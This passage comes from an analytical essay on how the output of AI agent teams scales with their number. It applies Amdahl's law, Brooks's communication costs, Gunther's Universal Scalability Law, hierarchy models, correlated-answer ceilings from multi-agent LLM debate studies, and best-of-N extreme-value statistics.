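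Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each method. The 2014 study had kept only slopes that were statistically different from zero, which excluded many of the low ones. Including them all lowered the average exponent by about 15 per cent, enough to bring 4/3 down to about 1.14. The critics had included each project's first months, when one or two developers often upload a large body of code they had already written, which makes small teams look very productive. Correcting both biases reduced the difference between the methods from 85 percentage points to 49. The lengths of the time windows may account for some of the rest, but Gut and Goldman did not vary them.

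In the broadest study so far, Gote and colleagues selected 201 projects so that every doubling of team size from 2 to 1,711 was represented, and counted output over 42-week windows. Doubling a team lowered output per member by 22 to 30 per cent, so total output rose 1.4- to 1.56-fold, an exponent between 0.49 and 0.64. The tool used to extract such data can also affect the results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software projects with four different tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held with all four tools, but in the third the tools' figures differed enough to change the conclusion.

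Gote and colleagues also tested whether the slope changes with size. In a simple regression, the decline in output per member steepened as teams grew. After they controlled for how many colleagues' code each developer edits and how much of the editing is to other people's code, the steepening disappeared and a constant exponent fitted equally well. This is the best support in the human data for a constant exponent across almost three orders of magnitude, but it is narrow because editing patterns also change as a team grows, so adding developers affects output through both size and editing patterns. Only 34 of the projects had more than 226 developers, so there is little data at the upper end of the range.

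### Enlarging one unit

Most human scaling exponents come from comparing different organisations or cities, whereas a lab that goes from a hundred agents to a million enlarges a single organisation. An exponent of 1.27 for patents means that a city with a hundred times the population of another has about 350 times the patents. A town of 100,000 that took in 9.9 million newcomers would not necessarily get 350 times its present patents. The larger city may have had a university for centuries, and may have drawn inventors away from the smaller one. If every city in a country grew at once, they could not all gain inventors this way.

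Researchers who study cities disagree about whether the exponents hold. According to *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws*, Bettencourt and his co-authors treat them as fixed properties of cities, while Denise Pumain and colleagues treat them as products of how a system of cities evolves. Under the second interpretation, the exponent for a given activity could change as the activity spreads.

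The software data are closer to what a forecaster needs, because the slopes in the 2014 study and the critics' single-project slopes follow one project through time. But nobody assigned extra developers at random. A serious bug or an approaching release brings in more people and also makes each of them busier, so a five-day window with many developers would show high output per head even if the extra people had no effect on the others. Over years, a project's age and size rise together, and an effect of age can easily be mistaken for an effect of size, as the early code uploads show. Pooling many projects avoids some of these problems but has the same problem as comparing cities, since large projects differ from small ones in more than headcount.

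### Why a city can grow without slowing down

Sornette and colleagues offer an argument that connects teams to cities. Treat a city as a collection of separate groups, such as firms and clubs, whose members work closely with one another and hardly at all with outsiders. Suppose each group's output rises with its size to the power 4/3, as in their software projects. Then the exponent for the whole city depends on how group sizes are distributed. Let z measure how quickly large groups become rare, so that the share of groups larger than g falls as 1/g^z. There are three cases:

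- If z is 1 or less, a few giant groups hold most of the people, and the city has the same exponent as a group, 4/3.
- If z is between 1 and 4/3, large groups still matter, and the city's exponent is (4/3)/z.
- If z is above 4/3, the many small groups dominate. A larger city simply has more of them, and the exponent is 1.

A z of about 1.16 gives the exponent of 1.15 that Bettencourt and his co-authors found for economic output. American firms have a z of about 1.25, which would give 1.07. Sornette and colleagues call the argument naive, and one part of it conflicts with their own data, because in the middle case the city's advantage comes from its largest groups, but their software projects stop following the 4/3 exponent beyond 30 or 40 developers.

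If large groups have an exponent of 1 or below, the third case is the natural one. A population that splits into independent groups of moderate size can grow a thousandfold with an exponent near 1, for the same reason that a second chip factory doubles output. This requires enough separate work for each new group. A population that has to work on one shared codebase or research problem is more like the projects that Gote and colleagues measured, where each doubling of the team adds only 40 to 56 per cent to output.

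## How do coordination and congestion bend the curve?

As a team that shares one codebase or one research problem grows, its output per head can fall because some steps have to wait for others, members spend time keeping one another informed, and they queue for the same files, reviewers and test machines. Computer scientists and economists have modelled each of these losses. In most of the models the local exponent falls as N grows, and in some it turns negative, so that extra agents reduce total output. How early that happens depends largely on how the organisation divides the work.

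### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl (1967) argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* that computers built from many processors would bring limited gains, because some work cannot be divided among them. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), the paper did not contain the formula now known as Amdahl's law, which later writers supplied.

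Let a be the share of a job that consists of serial work, meaning steps that must wait for earlier steps. (From here on, a has this meaning and no longer stands for the constant in Y = aN^λ.) If one worker takes one unit of time, N workers still need time a for the serial steps but finish the rest in (1 − a)/N. They are faster than one worker by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / (a + (1 − a)/N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1))

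As N grows, the term (1 − a)/N shrinks towards zero and S(N) approaches 1/a. If 2 per cent of the job is serial, no number of workers can finish it more than 50 times as fast as one worker can.

The local exponent is 1 − aS(N), which is the fraction of the ceiling that the team has not yet reached. With a serial share of a = 0.02, two workers are 1.96 times as fast as one, so the serial share has little effect on a small team. Forty-nine workers reach half the ceiling, where the exponent is 0.5, and a thousand reach 95 per cent of it, where the exponent is 0.05.

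Amdahl's law applies to AI agents with little change. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that it bounds the speed-up of coding teams of up to five agents. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the serial share of a project, because agents do the routine parts but a person has to settle whatever is new. If that takes one hour in every 20 hours of work, the project can go at most 20 times faster, even with a million agents.

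*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a loss from coordination by multiplying N by an efficiency E, which is below 1 partly because agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. If E is 0.5, a thousand agents perform like 500. But a constant E doesn't change the ceiling. With E at 0.5, a lab needs twice as many agents to get equally close to it. Coordination overhead bends the curve further only if E falls as N grows.

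Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson proposed in 1988 that the job should grow with the number of processors, N, which gives a speed-up of a + (1 − a)N, where a is the serial share of the running time. With a = 0.02, a thousand processors do 980 times as much work as one, whereas Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 48. The two formulas describe different situations. If a project needs two hours of planning, after which each agent has 98 hours of independent work, adding agents adds output almost in proportion. If every piece of work has to pass through the same reviewer, the serial work grows with the output and Amdahl's limit applies again. A lab that wants the answer to one question sooner is usually closer to Amdahl's case, while a lab with a long list of unrelated questions is closer to Gustafson's.

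### The number of links

Fred Brooks, who led the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explains in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why software managers who treat people and months as interchangeable finish late. The two are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat. When each step depends on the last, extra workers don't help at all. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

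Most software falls between these cases, because people can divide it but the parts have to fit together. New workers need training, which costs about the same for each one. Communication costs more. If each part of the task has to be coordinated separately with every other part, a team of n people has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs to keep in contact. Ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500.

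*Avalon-M1* (2026) converts the number of links into lost time. If each link takes up a fraction c of an agent's time, an agent linked to everyone else in a team of n has a fraction 1 − c(n − 1) left for the task. If c is 1 per cent, a team of 50 does about as much work as 25 agents with no links, which is the most any team can do at that value of c. A team of 101 would spend all its time communicating and produce nothing.

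The formula n(n − 1)/2 counts the pairs in a group of n that could communicate, and output suffers only if most of them have to. McConnell (1999), a writer on software engineering, had long repeated Brooks's warning against adding people to a late project but no longer thinks it true. He says it assumes that communication is a significant overhead. Brooks himself called the warning an outrageous oversimplification.

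His worked example also depends more on training than on the number of links. Three people have four months for a job, and the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The training takes three unplanned person-months, and the project ends up as late as it would have been without the newcomers. Because each newcomer is trained only once, this hurts a project with two months to run but has little effect on the exponent of a team that works together for years.

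One figure from Brooks allows a rough estimate of the exponent. More than a thousand people worked on OS/360 at its peak. To be generous to small teams, he supposes that a team of ten would need so much less communication that each member would be seven times as productive. If output per person falls sevenfold as staff grows a hundredfold, total output grows with an exponent of 0.58. The sevenfold figure is a manager's guess, meant as a bound, but the exponent falls within the range of 0.49 to 0.64 that Gote and colleagues later measured.

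### Queues

Congestion arises even among agents that never exchange messages, if they need the same reviewer, file or test machine. Suppose a machine takes an average of two minutes to test a change, and changes arrive at random. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is the service time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. At 50 per cent use, the average wait is 2 minutes. At 90 per cent it is 18 minutes, and at 99 per cent more than three hours. Going from 90 to 99 per cent use gets only a tenth more work out of the machine and makes the average wait eleven times as long.

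This textbook model assumes that changes keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue becomes. In practice, an agent stuck in the queue may not be able to submit anything else, which limits the queue's length. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) uses a model with this property, in which a fixed number of machines run, break down, and wait for a single repairman. Agents that write code and then wait for a test machine can be described the same way.

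Suppose each agent writes code for 98 minutes and then needs the test machine for 2. A single agent completes one change every 100 minutes. The test machine can handle one change every 2 minutes, so output cannot exceed 50 times that of a single agent. This is Amdahl's ceiling again, with a equal to 2/(2 + 98), or 0.02. Gunther proves that Amdahl's law gives this system's exact output in the worst case, when all the agents reach the machine at the same moment. Fifty agents would then produce about 25 times as much as one, compared with 50 times if they arrived at perfectly even intervals.

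Better scheduling can therefore double output near the bend, but it can't raise the ceiling, because the test machine would already be working continuously. Beyond that point, extra agents only lengthen the queue. With a thousand agents, each would spend almost 32 hours at the test machine for every 98 minutes of coding. A lab could buy more test machines, and this kind of congestion is often the easiest loss to remove, but it is harder to add a second person who can decide what the project is for.

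### The Universal Scalability Law

In Amdahl's law extra workers are at worst useless. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, which he proposed in 1993, also allows them to do harm:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N workers relative to that of one. The coefficient a measures contention, the time workers lose queueing for shared resources. The coefficient κ measures the time spent keeping workers consistent with one another, for example when many hold copies of data that any of them may change. Setting κ to zero gives Amdahl's law.

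The OS/360 project shows how much work it can take to keep everyone's information consistent. Its managers decided that every programmer should have a copy of the whole project workbook. *The Mythical Man-Month* reports that within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and each programmer had about 150 changed pages to file every day. If every worker produces changes and every worker has to read them all, the total reading grows with the square of the number of workers.

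In the repairman model, κ appears when repairs take longer as more machines wait. Gunther shows that κ equals a multiplied by the fraction by which each extra waiting machine lengthens a repair. If a = 0.02 and κ = 0.0001, each additional agent in the queue for the test machine makes a two-minute test 0.6 seconds longer, perhaps because there are more new changes to reconcile. The table shows the consequences.

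| Agents | Output, Amdahl's law (κ = 0) | Output, κ = 0.0001 | Local exponent, κ = 0.0001 | Power law through N = 1 and N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 0.82 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 34 | 25 | −0.01 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 8.3 | −0.82 | 595 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 5,003 |

Output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/κ), which is 99 agents. A lab that measured output only at one and ten agents would calculate an exponent of 0.92 and expect a thousand agents to produce 595 times as much as one. Under the law, a thousand agents produce 8.3 times as much as one, slightly less than ten agents do, and ten thousand produce less than a single agent does.

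The consistency cost would be hard to detect at ten agents, where it lowers output only from 8.47 to 8.41, less than 1 per cent. At a thousand agents, the same cost lowers output from 48 to 8.3. An experiment with ordinary noise would need teams of at least several dozen agents to detect a κ of this size.

The predicted fall in output past the peak is the least well supported part of the model. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* remarks that almost nobody except Gunther has analysed systems beyond the peak. Gunther argues that such a formula needs exactly these two coefficients to describe scaling in practice, but he also allows for more complicated models of how performance degrades after the peak. A lab that saw output falling could switch off 900 of its 1,000 agents and bring output back to 25. For a well-managed organisation, the law therefore implies a plateau, where the local exponent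 is zero. The negative exponents apply only if managers do not notice the decline or cannot tell which agents to stop.

Better tools can reduce both contention (a) and consistency overhead (κ), although the gains come slowly. The team size at which output peaks is proportional to 1/√κ, so moving the peak to a team ten times larger requires κ to be a hundred times smaller. Even then, output stays below 1/a, so contention has to fall as well.

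### Hierarchies

Organisations mostly lower these costs by limiting who has to talk to whom. A thousand people who each report to one superior, with one person at the top, need 999 links, instead of the 499,500 they would need if everyone talked to everyone. But the arrangement of the links matters more than their number. A single coordinator with 999 subordinates also has 999 links, and becomes a bottleneck like the test machine in the earlier example because every link leads to the coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports that when software agents' work was routed through a coordinator, quality and token use (the amount of text the models processed) stayed close to those of other systems, but the work took longer.

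A hierarchy with several levels spreads the load. If each manager has ten subordinates, three levels of reporting cover a thousand workers and six cover a million, so depth grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. In the model in *Avalon-M1*, the average member of a tree of n agents loses 2c(n − 1)/n of their time to communication, where c is the share of a member's time that each link takes. This loss never exceeds 2c. If each link takes 1 per cent, a thousand agents do the work of 980. Under this model, the exponent stays at almost exactly 1 however large the tree grows.

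That result leaves out delay and assumes that a report about 100,000 agents takes no longer to write or read than a report about ten. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) treats managers as processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. For example, one person needs 999 steps to add a thousand numbers, but a large enough group can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. A million numbers take 20 rounds. Delay grows very slowly with the amount of information, but adding managers cannot eliminate it.

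Such a delay eventually bends the curve for a job of fixed size. Suppose a job needs 1,000 hours of agent work and each level of a ten-way hierarchy adds one hour. The job takes 101 hours with ten agents, 12 with a hundred and 4 with a thousand. With ten thousand it takes 4.1 hours, because the extra level adds more time than the extra agents save. The job finishes fastest with about 2,300 agents. A job a thousand times larger would finish fastest with about 2.3 million, so a hierarchy can postpone the bend a long way if the job is large enough.

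Delay does more damage when circumstances change while information is moving up the hierarchy. Van Zandt (2001) observes that managers need time to combine information about a changing environment, even when they share the work. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* analyses hierarchies that let lower offices make some of the decisions. This allows a hierarchy to grow larger, but only until the top office costs more than its late information is worth. Faster information processing raises the best size, and a faster-changing environment lowers it. Both effects would apply to AI agents working on shared code. If the agents read reports ten times as fast as people but also change the code ten times as fast, the two effects may largely cancel.

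Hierarchies can also reduce how much each worker needs to know. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the unusual ones to specialists. If workers pass on 5 per cent of their problems, specialists pass on 5 per cent of those, and everyone takes the same time per problem, then one specialist can serve 20 workers and one second-level specialist can serve 400. The specialists therefore add about 5.3 per cent to the workforce at any size. The exponent stays at 1 as long as the share of unusual problems doesn't rise. If larger projects raise more questions that only the person at the top can answer, answering them becomes serial work.

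*The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016) estimates, from the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, that working in such hierarchies raises their productivity by at least 30 per cent. This is a gain in the level of output, and the estimate does not show whether the gain grows or shrinks with the size of the organisation.

### How large should a team be?

Brooks and Gunther both start with a job and ask what is lost by adding people. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994; first published in 1992) also counts what extra people add by letting everyone specialise. A surgeon who operates every day is better at it than a doctor who operates occasionally. But the more specialists a team has, the harder it is to combine their work, because they misunderstand one another, shirk, or hold out for a larger share.

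In one version of their model, net output per member of a team of n people is

y = Bn^g − cn^h

Here Bn^g is the gain per member from specialisation, cn^h is the output each member loses to coordination, and h is larger than g. Output per member, y, rises with team size until the two effects balance at n* = (gB/hc)^(1/(h−g)), then falls. Total output is ny, so its local exponent is above 1 in teams smaller than n*, exactly 1 at n* and below 1 in larger teams. The open-source projects described earlier show a broadly similar pattern, with faster-than-proportional growth only in teams of up to 30 to 50 people.

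Small changes in coordination cost can greatly change the best team size. If g is 0.2 and h is 0.5, halving c makes the best team ten times as large and raises output per member by 59 per cent. In the model, greater general knowledge also makes larger teams worthwhile. Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain why specialists rose from no more than about 15 per cent of physicians in the nineteenth century to more than 75 per cent of American physicians today.

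Adam Smith's older explanation is that the size of the market limits specialisation. Becker and Murphy reply with Smith's own example of pin-making. England had several pin factories, which should have merged into one if a finer division of labour were always worthwhile. They probably stayed separate because the cost of combining them exceeded the gain. Becker and Murphy admit that the factories may have made different kinds of pin or served separate local markets, so the example is only suggestive.

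Once a population is larger than n*, forming more teams raises output more than enlarging the existing ones. In the example above, a thousand agents in a single group produce 8.3 times as much as one agent, while ten independent groups of a hundred produce 252 times as much. Output can then grow in proportion to the number of groups, with an exponent of 1, like the factories in the replication argument. Firms do much of their remaining coordination with each other through prices, since a dressmaker can buy cloth without knowing how the mill works. Teams on one research problem need closer coordination than this to combine their results.

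### When the division of work keeps the exponent stable

A hierarchy, which lies between a single group and fully independent groups, can produce a true power law. With a = 0.02 and κ = 0.0001 as before, a team of ten agents produces 8.41 times as much as one agent. If ten teams lose the same share of their output to coordination as ten agents do, a division of ten teams produces 8.41², or 71, times as much as one agent. If the same share is lost at every level, ten divisions produce 8.41³, or 595, times as much, which matches the power law in the table for a thousand agents. Each further tenfold increase in agents multiplies output by 8.41 again, so the exponent, measured from one level to the next, stays at 0.92.

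For this to work, combining ten large units must take no more effort, relative to their work, than combining ten small ones. Software engineers try to achieve this by dividing a program into modules with fixed interfaces, so that someone working on one module need not know what happens inside the others. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed hiding those details from programmers altogether. Brooks objected in 1975 that this requires every interface to be complete and precise, and that relying on perfect definitions was "a recipe for disaster". He also thought a tree was a barely adequate picture of how people on a project communicate, which is why organisations add committees and task forces that cut across it. These link distant parts of the tree, and if the number of links grows faster than the workforce, some of the quadratic growth in coordination work returns.

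Gote and colleagues could fit a constant exponent to large software projects, which modestly supports the idea that people can keep this condition over a wide range. If every pair of developers had to spend a fixed amount of effort coordinating, output would have peaked at some team size and then fallen. But at the exponents they measured, ten teams combined into one do the work of only about three or four separate teams.

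Suppose instead that contention doubles at each level, because changes that affect whole divisions are harder to review than changes within a team. Then a is 0.02 among ten agents, 0.04 among ten teams, 0.08 among ten divisions and so on. A thousand agents produce 355 times as much as one, compared with 595 times under constant contention, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. A million agents produce about 5,500 times as much, compared with 354,000 times under constant contention. The exponent falls from 0.92 in the first tenfold step to 0.17 in the last, from 100,000 agents to a million.

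## How much do extra agents duplicate one another's work?

Agents that never wait for one another can still waste effort by duplicating one another's results. How much this duplication hurts output depends on how the team uses the results. If a team pools its answers, for example by voting, extra agents usually add almost nothing beyond a certain team size. A team that keeps only its best result continues to gain from extra agents, at a rate that depends on how common exceptionally good results are.

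### Why correlated answers reach a ceiling

Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity and the team averages their estimates. Each estimate has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one agent's error gives no information about another's. If ρ is 1, they always make the same error. The sum of the estimates has N variance terms of σ² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of ρσ², so the variance of the average is

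(σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of N_eff independent estimates would have variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ. The table gives N_eff for several correlations.

| ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
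| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The local exponent of N_eff is (1 − ρ) / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.01, it falls from 0.91 at ten agents to 0.5 at a hundred and 0.01 at ten thousand. The formula for N_eff is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the serial share, so a lab whose output levels off cannot tell from the curve alone whether its agents are waiting on serial steps or duplicating one another's work.

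Panels of AI models can have much higher correlations than 0.01. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges labelling 1,000 items were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, partly because weaker models had an equal vote.

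A ceiling on N_eff does not always limit accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the accuracy of a very large majority vote is limited by the share of questions that a typical agent is more likely to get wrong than right. Suppose each agent has an 80 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 60 per cent chance on the rest. The shared difficulty gives the votes a correlation of about 0.05, so N_eff cannot exceed 21, yet a large enough committee gets almost every question right. If the chance is instead 95 per cent on nine questions in ten and 30 per cent on the tenth, one agent gets 88.5 per cent right and a majority vote of a million agents gets 90 per cent.

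A single ρ is also a simplification. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which analyses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, lets the correlation differ between good and bad cases. A panel of code reviewers, for example, might make independent errors on sound code but all miss the same bug.

### Teams of 1 to 30 agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how correlation changes with team size by giving every agent in a team the same question. Two of their three question sets, MMLU-Hard (724 hard exam questions) and GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), were multiple choice with four options. The third, GSM-Hard, had 1,017 arithmetic word problems that required a numerical answer.

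Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other agents' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a placebo condition, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

To calculate N_eff, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how widely a team's answers were spread. They used 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. This equals 1 when all the agents agree and N when every agent gives a different answer. They then fitted a law in which the correlation falls with team size as cN^(−b):

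N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b))

The constant c sets the level of correlation, and b measures how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. The law has three regimes:

- If b = 0, the correlation is the same at every size. N_eff levels off at 1/c, and its local exponent falls to zero.
- If b is between 0 and 1, N_eff approaches N^b/c, a power law with a stable exponent of b.
- If b is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to N.

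Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to 44 combinations of model, question set and condition. They classed 36 as having a hard ceiling (b close to 0) and the other eight as growing more slowly than N (b between 0.17 and 0.36). The table gives N_eff for teams of 30 copies of their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
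| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

Thirty debating agents therefore gave about as much variety as one or two. Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the ceiling with a model in which each round of debate removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If the agents start with a correlation of 0.1 and each of two rounds removes half the disagreement, the correlation rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.775, which lowers the ceiling on N_eff from 10 to 1.3. Neither the starting correlation nor the pull towards the majority depends on team size in this model, so b is 0. N_eff could keep growing only if both shrank towards zero as the team grew.

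The debaters did learn from one another. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8 per cent of agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 0.5 per cent switched the other way. But teams of 30 reached 26.4 per cent accuracy with debate and 28.2 per cent with self-correction, compared with 10 per cent for one agent answering once. Most of the gain therefore came from reconsidering the answer. Debate also used about 46 times as much input text per effective agent, because each agent read everything the others wrote.

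### How far to trust the ceiling

Thirty of the 44 fits are for four-choice questions, where 2^H cannot exceed four however many agents answer. A ceiling was therefore certain, although the measured values were well below four. The other 14 fits are for GSM-Hard, where 2^H reached a ceiling in all six fits with debate and kept growing in all eight without it.

That growth came largely from agents giving different wrong answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also calculated N_eff for the main model from whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions. By this measure, every condition on GSM-Hard had a ceiling of 1.1 to 1.4 effective agents. A small test on 30 programming problems gave a similar result. With self-correction, the agents' code kept getting more varied as teams grew to ten (b = 0.31), but the programs mostly passed or failed the same tests (b = 0.08).

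One would expect a ceiling for identical copies that work separately, because the correlation between two copies depends on the model and the question, not on the number of copies. The correlation falls as agents are added only if each new agent differs from the existing ones, for example by using a different model or method, or by working on a different part of the problem.

Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. In debating teams, this raised the fitted ceiling on N_eff from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA, but b stayed at 0. The measured N_eff for mixed teams of 30 was lower, at 1.3, 2.3 and 1.3. Agents from different model families still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83 on MMLU-Hard, compared with 0.88 within a family. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of families would be equivalent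 to only about 1.2 independent agents.

More variety does not always help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that returns diminished in both identical and mixed teams, and that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved results. Agreement is not always a fault, because accurate agents find the same right answer, though a second copy then adds little. In the Bertalanič and Fortuna experiment, a reasoning model that got 87 per cent of MMLU-Hard right on its own had an N_eff of 1.02 in teams of five.

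### Predicting large teams from small ones

Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted their law to teams of two, three and five, then used it to predict N_eff for teams of 7 to 30. The table gives the average prediction error.

| Teams | Law with c and b | Constant correlation (b = 0) | Power law | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 8.3% | 32.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 14.1% | 40.8% | 69.7% |
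| Ministral-8B | 5.8% | 6.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Mixed models, debate | 27.4% | 27.4% | 38.5% | 80.6% |

The comparison with the power law and the logistic curve is unfair, because each has three adjustable parameters and can fit all three small-team results exactly, noise included, then predict larger teams badly. Constant correlation, which has one parameter, is a fairer comparison, and it does nearly as well as the full law. For mixed teams, which a lab would most want to predict, the error is more than a quarter.

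The paper's worked example for debate on GSM-Hard is also inconsistent. It lists N_eff/N as 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for teams of two, three and five, but the fitted c and b imply 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31.

Nearly all the models in the experiment were small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The agents had no tools and identical roles, each question had one right answer, and no team had more than 30 agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna advise anyone using larger teams to measure again. If the self-correction fit for GSM-Hard held up to a million agents, N_eff would rise from about 6 at 30 agents to about 93.

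### Keeping the best attempt

Voting can discard a right answer that only one agent found. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, while the vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time. Someone who could easily check the answers would have scored 14 percentage points higher than the vote with the same 15 models. Research results can often be checked, for example by running a proof checker or timing a program. A lab can then use best-of-N, running N attempts and keeping the one that scores highest.

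If each of N agents makes one independent attempt with a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, this chance is 1 per cent for ten agents, 63 per cent for a thousand and 99.995 per cent for ten thousand. The local exponent is close to 1 while success is unlikely and close to 0 once it is nearly certain.

Gains from repeated attempts last longer across a set of problems than on a single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts on 128 mathematics problems. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. But when many problems have success rates close to zero, the average failure rate across the set shrinks only as a power of N. If it falls as N^(−0.3), ten times the attempts leave half as many problems unsolved,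 and a thousand times the attempts leave an eighth as many.

Other results have a score, such as how much faster a program runs. Among N independent attempts each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that one further attempt sets a new record is about 1/N. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a precise version of this for any continuous distribution of scores. The typical best score, z, is therefore the level that a single attempt exceeds with probability 1/N. Solving for z gives the growth of the best score:

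- For an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding z is e^(−z). Setting it equal to 1/N gives z = ln N.
- For a normal distribution, the chance falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), which gives z ≈ √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.
- For a Pareto distribution, the chance is z^(−α), which gives z = N^(1/α). A smaller α means that extremely good results are more common.

The table applies these formulas to an increase from 100 agents to a million. It also includes the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normally distributed.

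| Distribution | Best score grows as | Local exponent at 100 | Local exponent at 1,000,000 | Gain from 100 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(2 ln N) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.7× |
| Exponential | ln N | 0.22 | 0.07 | 3× |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln N) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 9.2× |
| Pareto, α = 5 | N^(1/5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.3× |
| Pareto, α = 2 | N^(1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100× |

Of these distributions, only the Pareto gives a stable exponent. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) restates a classic theorem that explains why the Pareto is a special case. If the best of many independent draws settles into a fixed distribution after shifting and rescaling, that distribution must be one of three types. The Gumbel type covers the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions, for which the local exponent keeps falling. The Weibull type covers scores with an upper limit, for which the exponent falls to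 zero as the best score approaches the limit. The Fréchet type covers Pareto-like tails.

The formula for normal scores is accurate only for enormous N. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a more accurate one for up to 100 million draws. By that formula, the expected best is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.87 for a million. If attempts to speed up a program save 10 per cent of its running time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of ten would be expected to save about 13 per cent, the best of a thousand 16.5 per cent and the best of a million just under 20 per cent.

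The choice of unit affects the exponent here too, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution. If algorithms' efficiency gains follow a Pareto distribution, a lab that reports them as multiples of computing power saved will find a stable exponent of 1/α, while a lab that reports them as a number of doublings will find that they grow with ln N, so the exponent keeps falling.

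### Correlation costs less in a search

Correlation between agents reduces the expected best score but does not impose a ceiling on it. If scores are normal with correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a part that all the agents share and an individual part whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole score. Picking the best agent gains only from the individual part, so the expected best score is √(1 − ρ) times as far above the mean as it would be for independent agents. At ρ = 0.9, the best of a million agents is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the best of ten independent agents. Because this factor is the same for any number of agents, it does not change the local exponent, and the curve bends exactly as it would without correlation.

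Errors in scoring also reduce what a lab gains from a given number of agents. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring attempt is on average only half as far above the mean in quality as in score, measured in standard deviations.

### Kortum's model of research

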